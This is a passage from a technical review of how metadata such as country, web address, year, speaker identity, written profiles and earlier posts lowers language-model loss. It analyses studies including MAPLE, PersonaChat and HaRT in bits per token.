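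## Country and web address supplied in training, at evaluation, or both: MAPLE

Mukherjee and colleagues trained MAPLE, a family of matching news models, with and without metadata. They published losses for all four combinations of metadata in training and at evaluation. Neither StepFun nor Gao and colleagues published losses for matching models evaluated both with and without metadata.

### The models and the news

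The articles come from News on the Web, a corpus of English-language news that records each article's web address and country. Mukherjee and colleagues used about 4 million African articles, 10 million American, 7.5 million Asian and 5.6 million European, from 17 countries in all. They trained "local" models on articles from one continent and "global" models on articles from all four, using 41.9 billion tokens for every model. The local and global models had 0.5 billion or 1 billion parameters, and two more global models had 3 billion.

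The header gives the address, country and continent. Unlike Grover's metadata, it leaves out the headline, which the model has to predict as part of the text. Mukherjee and colleagues describe no equivalent of MeCo's cooldown, so the models trained with headers had apparently never processed an article without one before the evaluation.

### Perplexity in the four conditions

*Metadata Conditioned Large Language Models for Localization* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), the first version of the MAPLE paper, gives the perplexities for all four conditions. The first four rows below are for local models with 1 billion parameters, each tested on 1,000 new articles from its own continent. The last row is for a pair of global models of the same size with a slightly different architecture, which Mukherjee and colleagues added in the later version. The brackets show the change in loss, in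 bits per token, compared with using no metadata.

| Continent | No metadata | In training only | At evaluation only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 10.49 | 10.39 (−0.01) | 11.35 (+0.11) | 9.06 (−0.21) |
| America | 8.98 | 9.35 (+0.06) | 9.00 (0.00) | 8.35 (−0.10) |
| Asia | 8.29 | 8.49 (+0.03) | 8.24 (−0.01) | 7.53 (−0.14) |
| Europe | 9.32 | 9.63 (+0.05) | 9.33 (0.00) | 8.55 (−0.12) |
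| All four | 9.97 | 10.45 (+0.07) | 9.85 (−0.02) | 9.33 (−0.10) |

Loss is lowest in every row when metadata is supplied at both stages. Among the local models, supplying it at only one stage gives slightly or clearly higher loss than using no metadata in six of eight results. The other two results fall between those for no metadata and metadata at both stages, which is how the later version of the paper describes both single-stage conditions.

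Mukherjee and colleagues also suggest that metadata at evaluation contributes more than metadata in training alone. Outside Africa, the table supports this, but only to the extent that evaluation-only metadata does no harm and training-only metadata does. Neither contributes much by itself. A model has to learn in training what the headers predict and then receive a header at evaluation, so we can't meaningfully divide the improvement between the two stages. The same was true of the columnist and the date in the "Joy" and "Gloom" example.

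This table gives two estimates of the loss gap. Testing the metadata-trained local models with and without headers gives 0.16 to 0.20 bits per token. Comparing models trained with and without metadata, each tested in its training format, gives 0.10 to 0.14, excluding Africa. The first estimate includes any loss because the model is unused to a missing header, and any loss because training with headers made it worse at inferring the source. These perplexities can't separate the two effects.

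The African result needs more caution. Going from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters lowered the perplexity of the American model without metadata from 10.47 to 8.98, but lowered the African model's only from 10.63 to 10.49. On American articles, the larger African model did worse than the smaller one (26.24 against 23.58). Overfitting is a plausible cause. African articles average 243 tokens, so 4 million of them contain about 1 billion tokens, and a training budget of 41.9 billion tokens would repeat each article about 40 times, or fewer if the budget includes padding.

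On the other three continents, the matched-format gap averages 0.12 bits per token at both sizes. So the larger models show no sign of inferring the source better, but doubling the size of a small model is a weak test. The global model with 3 billion parameters also predicted better with metadata than without, though Mukherjee and colleagues show this only in a graph.

### The web address does most of the work

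Outside Africa, articles average between 254 and 341 tokens, so a gap of 0.10 to 0.14 bits per token adds up to between 27 and 47 bits per article. The country can account for very little of this, since it carries at most 2.8 bits even in Asia, which has seven countries. The continent adds no information for a local model because it is always the same.

To see which fields mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues trained additional global models, each with 1 billion parameters, with only parts of the header. The address alone worked better than the country alone or the continent alone. It also gave a slightly lower perplexity than the full header in every format they tested. Extra information can't hurt an ideal predictor, so this difference must come from training, perhaps by chance.

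The MAPLE paper explains the result by the fact that web addresses already reveal the country. Of 15.6 million addresses in the training data, 42.7 percent contain a country code, usually in an ending such as ".uk". Many of the rest would reveal the country through the name of a well-known newspaper.

But an ideal predictor couldn't gain 27 bits from the publisher's identity either, unless there were over 100 million equally likely publishers. For such a predictor, most of the gap would have to come from the path, which often contains a shortened version of the headline, the first thing the model has to predict. If copying from the address saved half the bits in a 60-bit headline, it would account for the low end of the range. The ablations don't test this because they always keep or remove the whole address. If the path doesn't explain most of the gap, the models must be failing to use clues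 in the text.

### Headers from unfamiliar continents

Another set of models suggests that location labels can't replace training data from the places they name. Mukherjee and colleagues trained global models on news from three of four continents, with and without metadata. Leaving out any continent raised perplexity, both on that continent's articles and on a mixture of all four. Metadata, such as "Nigeria" at the top of an article, did not make up for the missing news.

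This makes the local models' results on other continents surprising. The table shows the matched-format gap in bits per token for models with 1 billion parameters, calculated from the perplexities in the paper's first version.

| Trained on | Tested on Africa | Tested on America | Tested on Asia | Tested on Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| America | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
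| Asia | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Europe | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

In nine of the twelve cases where a model was tested on an unfamiliar continent, the gap is larger than on the model's own continent. The opposite should hold if the gap came mainly from what a model had learned about particular publishers and countries. The American model's gap was 0.16 bits per token on African articles and 0.10 on American ones, even though it was trained on no articles from Nigerian publishers and had never received "Nigeria" as a country label.

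Some of this may still be information about place. American newspapers sometimes cover Nigeria, so the model could learn from them that "Lagos" is more likely after the word "Nigeria". Copying headline words from the web address would also work anywhere in the world. Models trained without metadata gained almost nothing from the same headers, which is evidence against simple copying. If copying is the explanation, a model must need training with headers before it can copy from them.

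Swapping headers between articles from the same publisher would show how much of the gap comes from information about the individual article. The swapped header would still give the right publisher and country, so only that part of the gap would disappear.

### Questions with a different answer in each country

Mukherjee and colleagues were more interested in whether a model gives the correct answer for a particular place than in its loss. They built LocalNewsQA, a benchmark of 18,700 multiple-choice questions drafted by a language model and filtered by automatic checks. Of these, 17,000 name the country in their wording. The other 1,700 are ambiguous, and each is paired with two countries that have different correct answers.

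One of these asks for the paired names of a kindergarten program for four- and five-year-olds. The answer is "JK-SK" for Canada and "Pre-K-K" for the United States. (The question also says that "a province" is expanding the program, which rather gives Canada away. Three people checked a sample of 50 ambiguous questions, and a majority rejected four of them, mostly because the answer didn't really depend on the country.)

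The model receives the question twice, once with each country's metadata. Its score for each answer is the average log probability of the answer's tokens. A pair counts as a switch if the Canadian answer scores higher under the Canadian header and the American answer under the American one. These are the switch rates for the global models:

| Parameters | Trained without metadata | Trained with metadata | Difference |
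| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 6.04% | 7.78% | 1.74 points |
| 3 billion | 21.36% | 24.13% | 2.77 points |

Both columns have metadata in the prompt, because without it the two prompts are identical and no model can switch. The differences, about 30 and 47 questions out of 1,700, therefore isolate the effect of training with metadata. Each rate comes from one training run, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

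The larger models switch far more often, but their prompt is also different. The 3-billion-parameter prompt includes an instruction to answer for the named country and "not a different country", while the smaller models' prompt has a milder reminder. Models whose developers never used these headers can do as well. Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba, switched on about 25 percent of the pairs when given the metadata, although it had trained on much more text.

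A test like this can detect effects that would be hard to see in a loss gap. Suppose the country's name raises the probability of one word in a 300-token article from 0.1 to 0.9. The model goes from probably wrong to probably right about a fact, but the loss falls by only 3.2 bits on that word, or about 0.01 bits per token across the article. Slightly better spelling predictions throughout the article could produce the same gap without improving the model's predictions of any fact. Changing the label while keeping the text fixed also shows that the label caused the change in the prediction. The label-averaging estimate of the inference benefit depends on models responding to false labels in this way, but a neutral question is an easy case because nothing in it contradicts either label.

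The switch test can't show whether the model would have inferred the country on its own, because the prompt always supplies it. Comparing ambiguous questions with questions that name the country is more useful for that. With metadata at both stages instead of neither, accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose by 6.7 points for the smaller model and 9.2 for the larger. On the questions that name the country, it rose by only 0.9 and 2.1 points. The larger model can clearly use a country's name, but it gains little from the header when the question already names the country. The updating predictor gained little from the writer's name for the same reason.

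### How far a country can stand in for an author

A model trained without metadata can still infer a good deal about where an article is from by the end of its headline. Mukherjee and colleagues trained linear probes on the final-layer activations of such a global model at that point. The probes identified the article's continent 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and its country 52 percent of the time. After a fifth of the training steps, the figures were 49.5 and 40.5 percent, so this information becomes easier to extract as the model learns to predict news.

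The corresponding figures for the model trained with web addresses were 91.5 and 89.5 percent. Its probe used activations at the end of the address, before the headline, so these figures mostly reflect how well an address reveals a country. They aren't evidence that the model is better at inferring the country from text.

A writer is much harder to identify than a country. Choosing among 17 countries takes at most 4.1 bits of information, compared with about 20 for a million equally likely bylines. One mention of Lagos may be enough to identify the country, but it would help little in identifying which of Nigeria's journalists wrote the article. The country label also refers to the publisher, so a London newspaper's report from Lagos has the label "United Kingdom".

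Some differences between countries resemble differences between writers, such as whether someone writes "gas" or "petrol". Mukherjee and colleagues tried six prompts of this kind on the model trained with web addresses. Changing the address from an American to a British one shifted its predictions, but the locally expected word ranked only 64th on average among possible next tokens. With so few prompts, this is at most a hint that the model has learned national habits of wording. A country label probably predicts mostly subject matter, including place names, institutions and sports, which any competent reporter in the country would write about.

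### Dates and politics in old newspapers

Researchers had tried other labels before MAPLE. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, by Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022), supplied the date so that a model could learn facts that change over time. *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better*, by Beelen and van Strien (2022), added dates and political labels to nineteenth-century British newspapers and measured the effect on prediction.

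The MAPLE researchers started with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained it further on about half a billion tokens. DistilBERT is a *masked* language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. To compute its *pseudo-perplexity*, they hid each token in turn and combined the probabilities the model gave to the hidden tokens, as in ordinary perplexity. The label stayed visible throughout and was not scored.

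| Label | Fragments of 64 tokens | Gap in bits per token | Fragments of 128 tokens | Gap in bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.94 | | 25.72 | |
| Year | 31.49 | 0.06 | 24.97 | 0.04 |
| Year, hidden 25% of the time in training | 30.97 | 0.09 | 24.59 | 0.06 |
| Newspaper's politics | 31.63 | 0.06 | 25.58 | 0.01 |

The conversion to bits is rough because these figures are averages of per-fragment scores. The scores vary enormously, and badly scanned pages strongly affect the average. The gap is smaller for the longer fragments with every label, as we would expect if the surrounding words reveal the period and the politics. However, the two lengths come from different samples of text.

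The entropy ceiling doesn't apply to these gaps because it depends on adding up predictions made in order, each from earlier tokens only. A masked model can use the same clue to the date, such as a minister's name, to predict each of the other words in the fragment. It can also use later words, so the label should help it less than it helps a model that predicts from left to right.

Beelen and van Strien also measured the inference directly by hiding the year and having the model predict it from 100 tokens of text. The model from the second row of the table was off by 8.2 years on average, compared with 13.9 for always guessing the most common year. Removing any years mentioned in the text raised the average error only to 8.6. Hiding the year more often in training improved the guesses. When it was hidden 75 percent of the time, the average error was 6.1 years, and pseudo-perplexity with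 the year supplied was almost the same as at 25 percent. In this experiment, at least, practice at inferring a label didn't noticeably weaken the model's use of it.

Changing the year from 1860 to 1810 switched the model's prediction for the hidden word before "Majesty" from "her" to "his". Every British writer of the period would have made the same change, whatever their style. In this collection, political leaning nearly identifies the newspaper, though it sounds more like a trait of the writer than the year does. *The Sun* supplied more than four fifths of the liberal text, and all the radical text came from *The Statesman*. A model could therefore predict the label "radical" by recognising the layout or regular features of *The Statesman*, without having learned anything about radical writing.

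## Speaker labels and written profiles in dialogue models

Dialogue data can identify the person behind each line, which is more specific than MAPLE's country and website labels. Lines of dialogue are also short, so a model has little text from which to infer who is speaking. Between 2016 and 2023, several research groups measured how much a speaker label or written description lowers the loss on dialogue and social media posts. Most used small recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced, so the exact reductions are mainly of historical interest. The experiments still show which kinds of information about a person help with prediction.

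### A vector for each television character

Li and colleagues built their 2016 models from LSTMs, networks that process one word at a time and keep a running summary. One LSTM processes the incoming message and passes its summary to a second LSTM, the *decoder*, which predicts the reply word by word.

The standard decoder uses its summary so far and a vector for the latest word. The speaker version appends the speaker's vector to these two. The decoder multiplies the combined list by a matrix of learned weights, and the result controls what it keeps in its summary and what it predicts next.

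The vectors start out random, but by the end of training, people who give similar replies have similar vectors. If one person who sounds British has said "in the UK" when asked where they live, the model becomes more likely to predict the same answer for someone else who sounds British, even if nobody ever asked that person. This resembles author inference, but it happens during training, and the vector stores the result, so the model doesn't have to infer it again from each new line.

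Li and colleagues also tried supplying the *addressee*, the person the speaker is replying to. Their example is Ross in the American comedy *Friends*, who talks differently to his sister Monica than to Rachel, his on-and-off girlfriend. This version combines the speaker's and addressee's vectors into one and gives it to the decoder.

They tested both versions on scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, with 13 main characters and 69,565 turns of dialogue. This is too little text to train a model from scratch, so they first trained on 60 to 70 million subtitle lines that don't identify the speaker.

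| Information supplied | Perplexity | Loss gap in bits per token | Share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.3 | | |
| Speaker | 25.4 | 0.10 | 2.2% |
| Speaker and addressee | 25.0 | 0.13 | 2.7% |

To compare these gaps with the entropy ceiling, we need the length of a typical line. *Reference-less Analysis of Context Specificity in Translation with Personalised Language Models* (Vincent, Dowek and colleagues, 2023) uses collections of film and television dialogue that average 8 to 11 words per line. At ten tokens per line, naming the speaker saves about 1 bit per line. The ceiling is log₂(13), or 3.7 bits, for 13 equally likely speakers. If the series can be identified from the previous line, about seven candidates remain and the ceiling drops to 2.8 bits. The saving is below both ceilings, so this gap could come entirely from not knowing who is speaking, whereas Grover's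 gap was too large for the publisher, date and byline to explain.

On lines this short, the gap should also be close to the full value of knowing the speaker. If the total gap were 1 bit, an ideal predictor would still have 2.7 of its 3.7 bits of uncertainty about the speaker at the end of the line. It would have had little chance to benefit from inferring the speaker, so the gap would include nearly all of the label's value. In a long monologue, the inference benefit would account for most of that value instead.

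Supplying the addressee as well reduces the loss by only another 0.02 bits per token, or 0.23 bits per ten-token line. Li and colleagues suspect that the scripts contain too little dialogue to show how each pair of characters interacts. Even this small reduction may arise simply because people sometimes address each other by name. In one example, the model replied "Of course, I love you, Emily" when Emily was the addressee. If knowing the addressee saved 3 bits whenever a line contained that person's name, names in one line out of 13 would account for the whole reduction.

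The Twitter gap was larger, at 0.16 bits per token, but also well below its ceiling. Choosing among 74,003 equally likely users takes 16.2 bits. Tweets were limited to 140 characters in 2012, when these users were posting, and even a 30-token reply would have a total gap of only about 5 bits.

Some of what these vectors stored was regional. Li and colleagues picked ten users at random and had the model answer as each of them. When asked what it had eaten for dinner, the model answered "spag bol", a British name for spaghetti bolognese, for three users and Mexican food for another. The answers fit where the users seem to live, but thousands of other people in the same places would give them too.

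### Adding thousands of posts by the same person

Li and colleagues trained two Twitter models on replies by the same users and gave only one of them labels showing who wrote each reply. Luan, Brockett and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning for Speaker-Role Adaptation in Neural Conversation Models*, reported much larger falls in perplexity, but they also gave their model extra text.

The baseline trained on about 4 million conversations involving 7,000 Twitter users. The researchers then chose 20 other very active users and kept their conversations for development and testing, so the baseline had never processed anything by the people it had to predict. The improved models also trained on at least 9,000 ordinary posts by each of these 20 people. An additional network read each post and used the conversation model's decoder to reproduce it, which trained the decoder to produce that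 person's sentences.

| Model | Perplexity in development | Gap in bits per token | Perplexity in the final test | Gap in bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 56.33 | | 61.17 | |
| A separate model for each person | 32.27 | 0.80 | 39.83 | 0.62 |
| One kind of model with a vector for each person | 44.96 | 0.33 | 43.21 | 0.50 |

In the final test, perplexity falls by 35 and 29 percent. Measured in bits, these falls are three to four times the gap in Li and colleagues' Twitter experiment. They can't be explained by the baseline's uncertainty about which person is replying. If a model had already learned all 20 people's habits, naming the person would reduce its total loss by at most log₂(20), or 4.3 bits, per reply. The larger gap, 0.62 bits per token, exceeds that in any reply of seven tokens or more. The baseline did worse because it had never had a chance to learn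 about these people.

A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the same number of posts by somebody else. This would show how much of the fall comes from extra training on tweets, though a good control would also need to match the subject. One of the 20 people answered technical questions on Twitter, and the model learned to suggest clearing the cache and cookies. It might have learned that equally well from posts by a colleague on the same support desk.

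Luan and colleagues found that perplexity fell most for people with an obvious role or style, such as a support worker and a user who expressed strong feelings with many exclamation marks. It fell much less for people who mostly chatted about daily life. An average over 20 people therefore depends heavily on which people are included, and the most active accounts may be more repetitive than most. The results also changed a good deal between development and testing. Luan and colleagues think the separate models overfitted to the development data, which would explain why the models' advantage shrank.

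### A personal vector for every word

A single vector has to represent everything about how a person writes. In *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings*, Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020) instead learned a separate vector for each word a person uses. For one Reddit user, the words closest to "health" included "insurance" and "reform", while for another they included "mental" and "professional". The model receives both the general vector for each word and the user's own version.

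Welch and colleagues used posts by 100 of Reddit's most active users. Their results include a useful check on the size of the model:

| Model | Perplexity | Change in loss, in bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General word vectors | 65.53 | |
| General word vectors, twice as long | 64.21 | −0.03 |
| General word vectors and one vector per user | 66.70 | +0.03 |
| General and personal word vectors | 62.43 | −0.07 |

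Personal word vectors lowered perplexity by 4.7 percent. Lengthening the general vectors, without adding information about the user, achieved about two fifths of that reduction in loss. The personal vectors' remaining advantage was 0.04 bits per token, or about 1.2 bits over an average post of 29 tokens. Knowing which of 100 equally likely users wrote a post could save at most 6.6 bits on average.

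Using one vector per user made predictions slightly worse, although Li and colleagues' speaker vectors had helped on Twitter. Both kinds of vector identify the writer equally well, so an ideal predictor would gain equally from either. The difference must come from how well each network learned to use that information.

The vectors also provide evidence about where people differ. Welch and colleagues compared each user's version of a word with the general version and examined the 5,000 words that differed most. Toward the most different end of the list, they found more function words (such as "the" and "of") and more words about space, time, thinking and social life. Adjectives and nouns also became more common. These weren't always the words that became easier to predict:

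| Type of word | Perplexity with general vectors | Perplexity with personal vectors | Reduction in bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 95.9 | 85.4 | 0.17 |
| Punctuation | 10.9 | 10.2 | 0.10 |
| Emotion | 88.3 | 82.7 | 0.09 |
| Nouns | 632.5 | 597.7 | 0.08 |
| Social life | 48.7 | 46.7 | 0.06 |
| Function words | 68.8 | 67.6 | 0.03 |
| Space and time | 28.7 | 28.5 | 0.01 |
| Thinking | 73.4 | 73.3 | 0.00 |

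A likely explanation is that the personal vectors represent words the model has already read, so they help it predict what comes next. If someone uses "because" in an unusual way, their vector for it will reflect that, which helps the model predict the words that follow but not "because" itself. The reduction for punctuation may be the best sign of style in this experiment, since punctuation depends little on the subject. The reduction for nouns could easily come from people's favourite subjects. Welch and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may capture both topic and style, and suggest modelling individual Reddit forums to separate the two.

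### Written profiles and copied words

Unlike a learned vector, a written profile can describe someone new, but it also contains words that the model can copy.

In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) tested this with PersonaChat, a collection of 10,907 conversations between paid workers recruited online. Other workers had written 1,155 short profiles, each with at least five sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" or "I like swimming". The researchers gave each participant a random profile and asked them to play that character while getting to know their partner.

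People tend to repeat words they have just read. The software rejected messages that obviously copied the profile, but it couldn't stop people from reusing a word or a title. In one conversation, a participant whose profile mentioned four children and a love of *Game of Thrones* soon wrote that they were about to watch *Game of Thrones* with their children. Seeing the profile would make the title very easy to predict, when it would otherwise be very hard.

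To make copying less useful, Zhang and colleagues had another group of workers rewrite every profile without reusing its main words. "Horses are my favorite animal" became "I am into equestrian sports", and "I am on a diet now" became "I need to lose weight". The conversations stayed the same, so the participants had read only the original wording.

The researchers compared two ways of supplying a profile. One model received it as extra text before the conversation. The other stored each sentence of the profile separately and, at each word of its reply, gave more weight to the sentences that seemed relevant. Without a profile, the two models are identical.

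| Profile supplied | Perplexity, profile as extra text | Gap in bits per token | Perplexity, profile stored by sentence | Gap in bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.08 | | 38.08 | |
| Speaker's, original wording | 40.53 | −0.09 | 34.54 | 0.14 |
| Speaker's, reworded | 40.65 | −0.09 | 38.21 | 0.00 |
| Partner's, original wording | 41.48 | −0.12 | 36.42 | 0.06 |
| Partner's, reworded | 41.95 | −0.14 | 37.75 | 0.01 |

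With the better method, the speaker's original profile lowered the loss by 0.14 bits per token, and the reworded profile didn't lower it at all. Both describe the same character, so most of the original profile's effect probably depends on words it shares with the messages. Participants could write at most 15 words per message, so the reduction is only about 2 bits even for a long message. One copied word in every five messages would account for all of it if the profile lowered the loss on each copied word by 10 bits.

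The rewording also changed some of the information, which weakens this conclusion. Zhang and colleagues asked for a related characteristic that the same person might have, rather than an exact paraphrase. For example, "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan", but someone playing the basketball fan might never mention Jordan. Part of the gap may have disappeared because the new sentence was less relevant.

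Reworded profiles still helped somewhat in another of their tests, in which models chose the real reply from 20 candidates. Without a profile, one model was right 31.8 percent of the time. With a reworded profile, it was right 35.4 percent of the time if it had trained on reworded profiles, but only 30.2 percent if it had trained on the originals. Training on the originals apparently taught it to rely on matching words, and it had to train without such matches before it could use the profile's meaning.

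The zero gap therefore depends on the 2018 model as well as on the profiles. In Xu and colleagues' terms, a reworded profile contained information that this model couldn't use. A current model should easily connect equestrian sports with horses, so repeating the experiment with one would show how much of the gap returns when the profile and the conversation use different words. PersonaChat has been public for years, so the researcher would also need to check that the model hadn't trained on its conversations.

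But even if a model used the profiles perfectly, we wouldn't learn how much the writer matters, because the profiles describe the characters the participants were playing. A participant who writes long sentences and never uses capital letters would probably do so whether playing a vegetarian or a bodybuilder. The profile doesn't mention these habits, so even with the profile, the model has to infer them from the earlier messages.

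### Film characters and the films they appear in

Vincent and colleagues wanted to know whether a description of someone could replace examples of their speech. They annotated 863 film characters with up to seven kinds of information, including age, profession, country, a short description and a typical quotation. They also recorded each film's genre, plot, year, country, age rating and writers. They ran a second test on a private collection of nine television series with 159 annotated characters.

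Their model is a transformer that turns each annotation into a vector representing its meaning, and it can use all of these vectors when predicting a line. Two characters with similar descriptions therefore have similar vectors, even if one of them never appeared in training. The comparison model receives no annotations but also has 159 million parameters in total. Matching the size matters because a comparison model with 91 million parameters had a perplexity up to 0.75 points higher, or about 0.05 bits per token. The results are averages over five training runs, with the loss gap in brackets.

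| Lines tested | No information | Character | Film or series | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Films, familiar characters | 23.38 | 22.37 (0.06) | 22.04 (0.09) | 22.13 (0.08) |
| Films, new characters | 23.62 | 23.28 (0.02) | 22.00 (0.10) | 22.31 (0.08) |
| Television, familiar characters | 18.41 | 17.55 (0.07) | 17.29 (0.09) | 17.21 (0.10) |
| Television, new characters | 17.11 | 16.49 (0.05) | 16.21 (0.08) | 16.35 (0.07) |

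Describing the character lowers the loss in every case, including for characters new to the model. Describing the film or series always lowers it more, and adding a character description to that makes almost no difference. The addition lowers the loss by less than 0.01 bits per token for familiar television characters and raises it slightly in the other three cases.

The chain rule explains how the character can appear to matter when supplied alone. A description of a lawyer framed for jury tampering reveals that the film is a courtroom drama, but so does the plot summary, and the character's separate contribution is only the information that the summary doesn't provide. The small rises show that the model didn't use the two descriptions together very well, so the character's true contribution could be somewhat larger than the table suggests. About half of the lines in each collection also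 have no character description, which would make the average gap for familiar characters smaller.

"Author" is also an awkward word for a film character, because a screenwriter writes every character's lines. The information about the film includes its writers' names, so some of its benefit may come from knowing the real author. Vincent and colleagues didn't test the names separately from the plot and genre.

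They tested each kind of information about the character separately. Descriptions, professions and quotations reduced perplexity by about 5 to 6 percent, compared with at most 1 to 2 percent for age, religion and country. These reductions are too high because they are measured against the smaller comparison model. The larger one, without any annotations, did better than the model given only age, religion or country. The description alone provided about nine tenths of the benefit of the whole character profile. At least in scripts, a few sentences about someone's life seem to help predict what they say much more than broad social categories do.

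The words that became more predictable mostly reflect the story. For new film characters, they included "shark", "ship", "casino" and "crew". For a teenage spy in a television comedy, they included "spy", "mission" and "Mom". One exception was swearing, which became easier to predict for a young British character sentenced to community service. Swearing is partly a matter of style, although it also depends on what the programme allows.

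Vincent and colleagues also used the loss gap on individual lines to judge whether a translation suited its context. One result shows how strongly subject matter can affect the gap. In a cooking show, someone says "Try the balls", probably meaning meatballs or dough balls. One system's Polish translation referred to footballs, and another's to eggs. Both translations are wrong, but information about the programme made the footballs less likely and the eggs, which suit a cooking show, much more likely.

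One study compared written descriptions with further training on a character's own dialogue, using five television characters with at least 3,000 lines each. The average perplexity was 19.19 for the general model, 17.84 after further training on each character, and 17.87 with the character and series descriptions. Compared with the general model, these are reductions of 0.11 and 0.10 bits per token, so a few lines of annotation worked about as well as thousands of lines of dialogue. The series description alone gave 17.94, so much of what the model gained from a character's own lines may have been knowledge of the series.

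The gap from further training is only about a sixth of the 0.62 bits that Luan and colleagues found. The two experiments used different kinds of text, but their different baselines could also explain much of the discrepancy. Luan and colleagues' baseline had no information about the 20 people in their experiment, whereas Vincent and colleagues' general model had already trained on dialogue from the same series, so further training could only refine what it had learned.

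### Profiles and current models

Larger models can read a profile as ordinary text, which makes it easier to supply one. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trains models to predict what people write to chatbots, and measures perplexity on real users' messages from the WildChat and PRISM collections. It supplies the user's intent, meaning what the user wants from the conversation. Even models trained without intents predicted the messages better when they received one. In MAPLE, by contrast, headers barely helped models trained without them. A written intent may be easier to use because it is in plain language, but it also reveals the subject of the message, much as a headline does, and doesn't describe the person.

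*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) measures how well models predict customers' replies in marketing calls. A version of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on real calls had a perplexity of 58.48 when it received only the conversation so far. A version with a profile of the business reached 43.04, a gap of 0.44 bits per token, which is more than four times the speaker gap for the television scripts. The business profile indicates what the company is likely to bring up and what customers are likely to worry about. Every customer in a marketing campaign could have the same business profile, so the gap shows how much the situation can matter when the individual is still unknown. The paper also calls the customer's own profile critical for predicting real replies.

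*Less Is Personal* (2026) includes the control that most of these experiments lack, a profile of the wrong person. It describes a method for building short user profiles, and measures how much a profile raises the log probability of a reference text for that user. With the user's own profile, the increase was 0.041 per token. With the profile of another user whose content was similar, it was 0.024. (If these are natural logarithms, the increases are 0.059 and 0.035 bits.)

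Almost three fifths of the increase therefore doesn't depend on having the right person's profile. Someone who compared only the user's own profile with no profile would have attributed the whole increase to information about the user. The quality of the model's writing hardly changed, falling from 100.0 to 99.1 on an index, so a test that scored only generated text could easily have missed the difference between the two people.

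The other 0.017 per token is a better estimate of what the profile adds about the individual. It doesn't measure style alone, because two users with similar content can still differ in the details, and a profile can record those details. The comparison also excludes the one in eight records for which the researchers found no suitable match. Those users may have the most unusual interests, and the correct profile might help most with them.

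## A person's earlier posts as context: human language modelling

A profile describes someone in a few sentences that somebody has to write. Anyone active online already has earlier posts, and these show the spelling and phrasing that a profile leaves out. Soni and colleagues built HaRT (human-aware recurrent transformer) to predict a person's next post from the earlier ones. Its loss was 0.89 bits per token lower than a model's without the earlier posts, over five times the gap that Li and colleagues' speaker vectors produced on Twitter. But earlier posts contain much more than evidence about who is writing, and the model without them had other disadvantages.

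Soni and colleagues call the task *human language modelling*. Ordinary training treats two posts by one person as no more closely related than posts by two strangers. *Large Human Language Models* (2023), a position paper from the same team, compares this to the *ecological fallacy*, the statistical error of treating observations from one group as independent.

### How HaRT carries posts forward

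HaRT is a 12-layer GPT-2 model with a memory added. Within each 1,024-token block of a person's posts it works like GPT-2, so each prediction can draw on every earlier token in the block. Between blocks it passes on a *user vector*, which it updates after each one:

new vector = tanh(W₁ × old vector + W₂ × activations from layer 11)

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂, and tanh keeps every number between −1 and 1. In the next block, the second layer combines the user vector with each token's activations to compute that token's *query*, the list of numbers that determines which earlier tokens it attends to. The user vector therefore affects predictions by changing which parts of the current block the model uses. No user has a history in the first block, so all users start with the same vector, an average over posts by more than 500 people.

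The 17 million training messages come from 96,000 people, with at most eight blocks per person, so a block holds at least 22 messages on average. In the middle of a typical block, HaRT can use ten or more earlier messages directly, regardless of what the user vector contains. Much of the benefit of history could come from this ordinary context.

### The fall in perplexity

The posts come from about 100,000 people, half on Facebook and half on Twitter, between 2009 and 2020. Each person had written at least 50 posts and 1,000 words. Soni and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 people whose posts they had left out of training.

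| Model | Perplexity | Loss in bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 without further training | 116.35 | 6.86 |
| GPT-2 further trained on single messages | 48.51 | 5.60 |
| HaRT | 26.11 | 4.71 |

The gap between the last two rows is 0.89 bits per token, or 16 percent of the loss without history. Over a 30-token tweet it adds up to 27 bits. (An appendix gives HaRT's perplexity on the same test set as 27.5, which would make the gap 0.82 bits.)

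The appendix also reports results for people whose other posts were in the training data. Perplexity fell from 53.7 to 27.6, a gap of 0.96 bits. Training on those other posts may have helped HaRT, but the test posts were also different and harder for GPT-2, so part of the larger gap could come from the text.

Models trained with more history per person made better predictions. Perplexity fell considerably between two and four blocks per person, and by less between four and eight. But the number of people stayed the same, so a model trained on eight blocks per person could have had up to four times as much training text as one trained on two, which may explain some of the improvement. Evaluating one trained model with different amounts of history would remove this problem.

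### Why the gap is larger than with labels

GPT-2 processed each message separately, so it had to infer the writer from scratch every time. To see the effect in the two-writer example, suppose one writer produces 100 letters as 25 messages of four letters each. An ideal predictor that keeps no information between messages has an average loss of 0.70 bits per letter, compared with 0.48 for one that does. This difference of 0.22 bits per letter is about 22 times the reduction from giving the second predictor the writer's name.

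The predictor that remembers earlier messages is given no name or label. It gains 0.22 bits per letter by inferring the writer from those messages, so this gain is part of the inference benefit. A history experiment may therefore be more useful than a label experiment for estimating how much author inference contributes to prediction. But the letters in this example reveal only who is writing. Real posts also reveal what the person is writing about, so the limit on what an author label can add doesn't apply to them.

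If someone has just posted about a football match, their next post will probably mention the same teams. The earlier post would help a model predict the next one even if a friend took over the account in between. If someone ends every post with the same hashtag, the model can predict it by copying, without inferring anything else about them.

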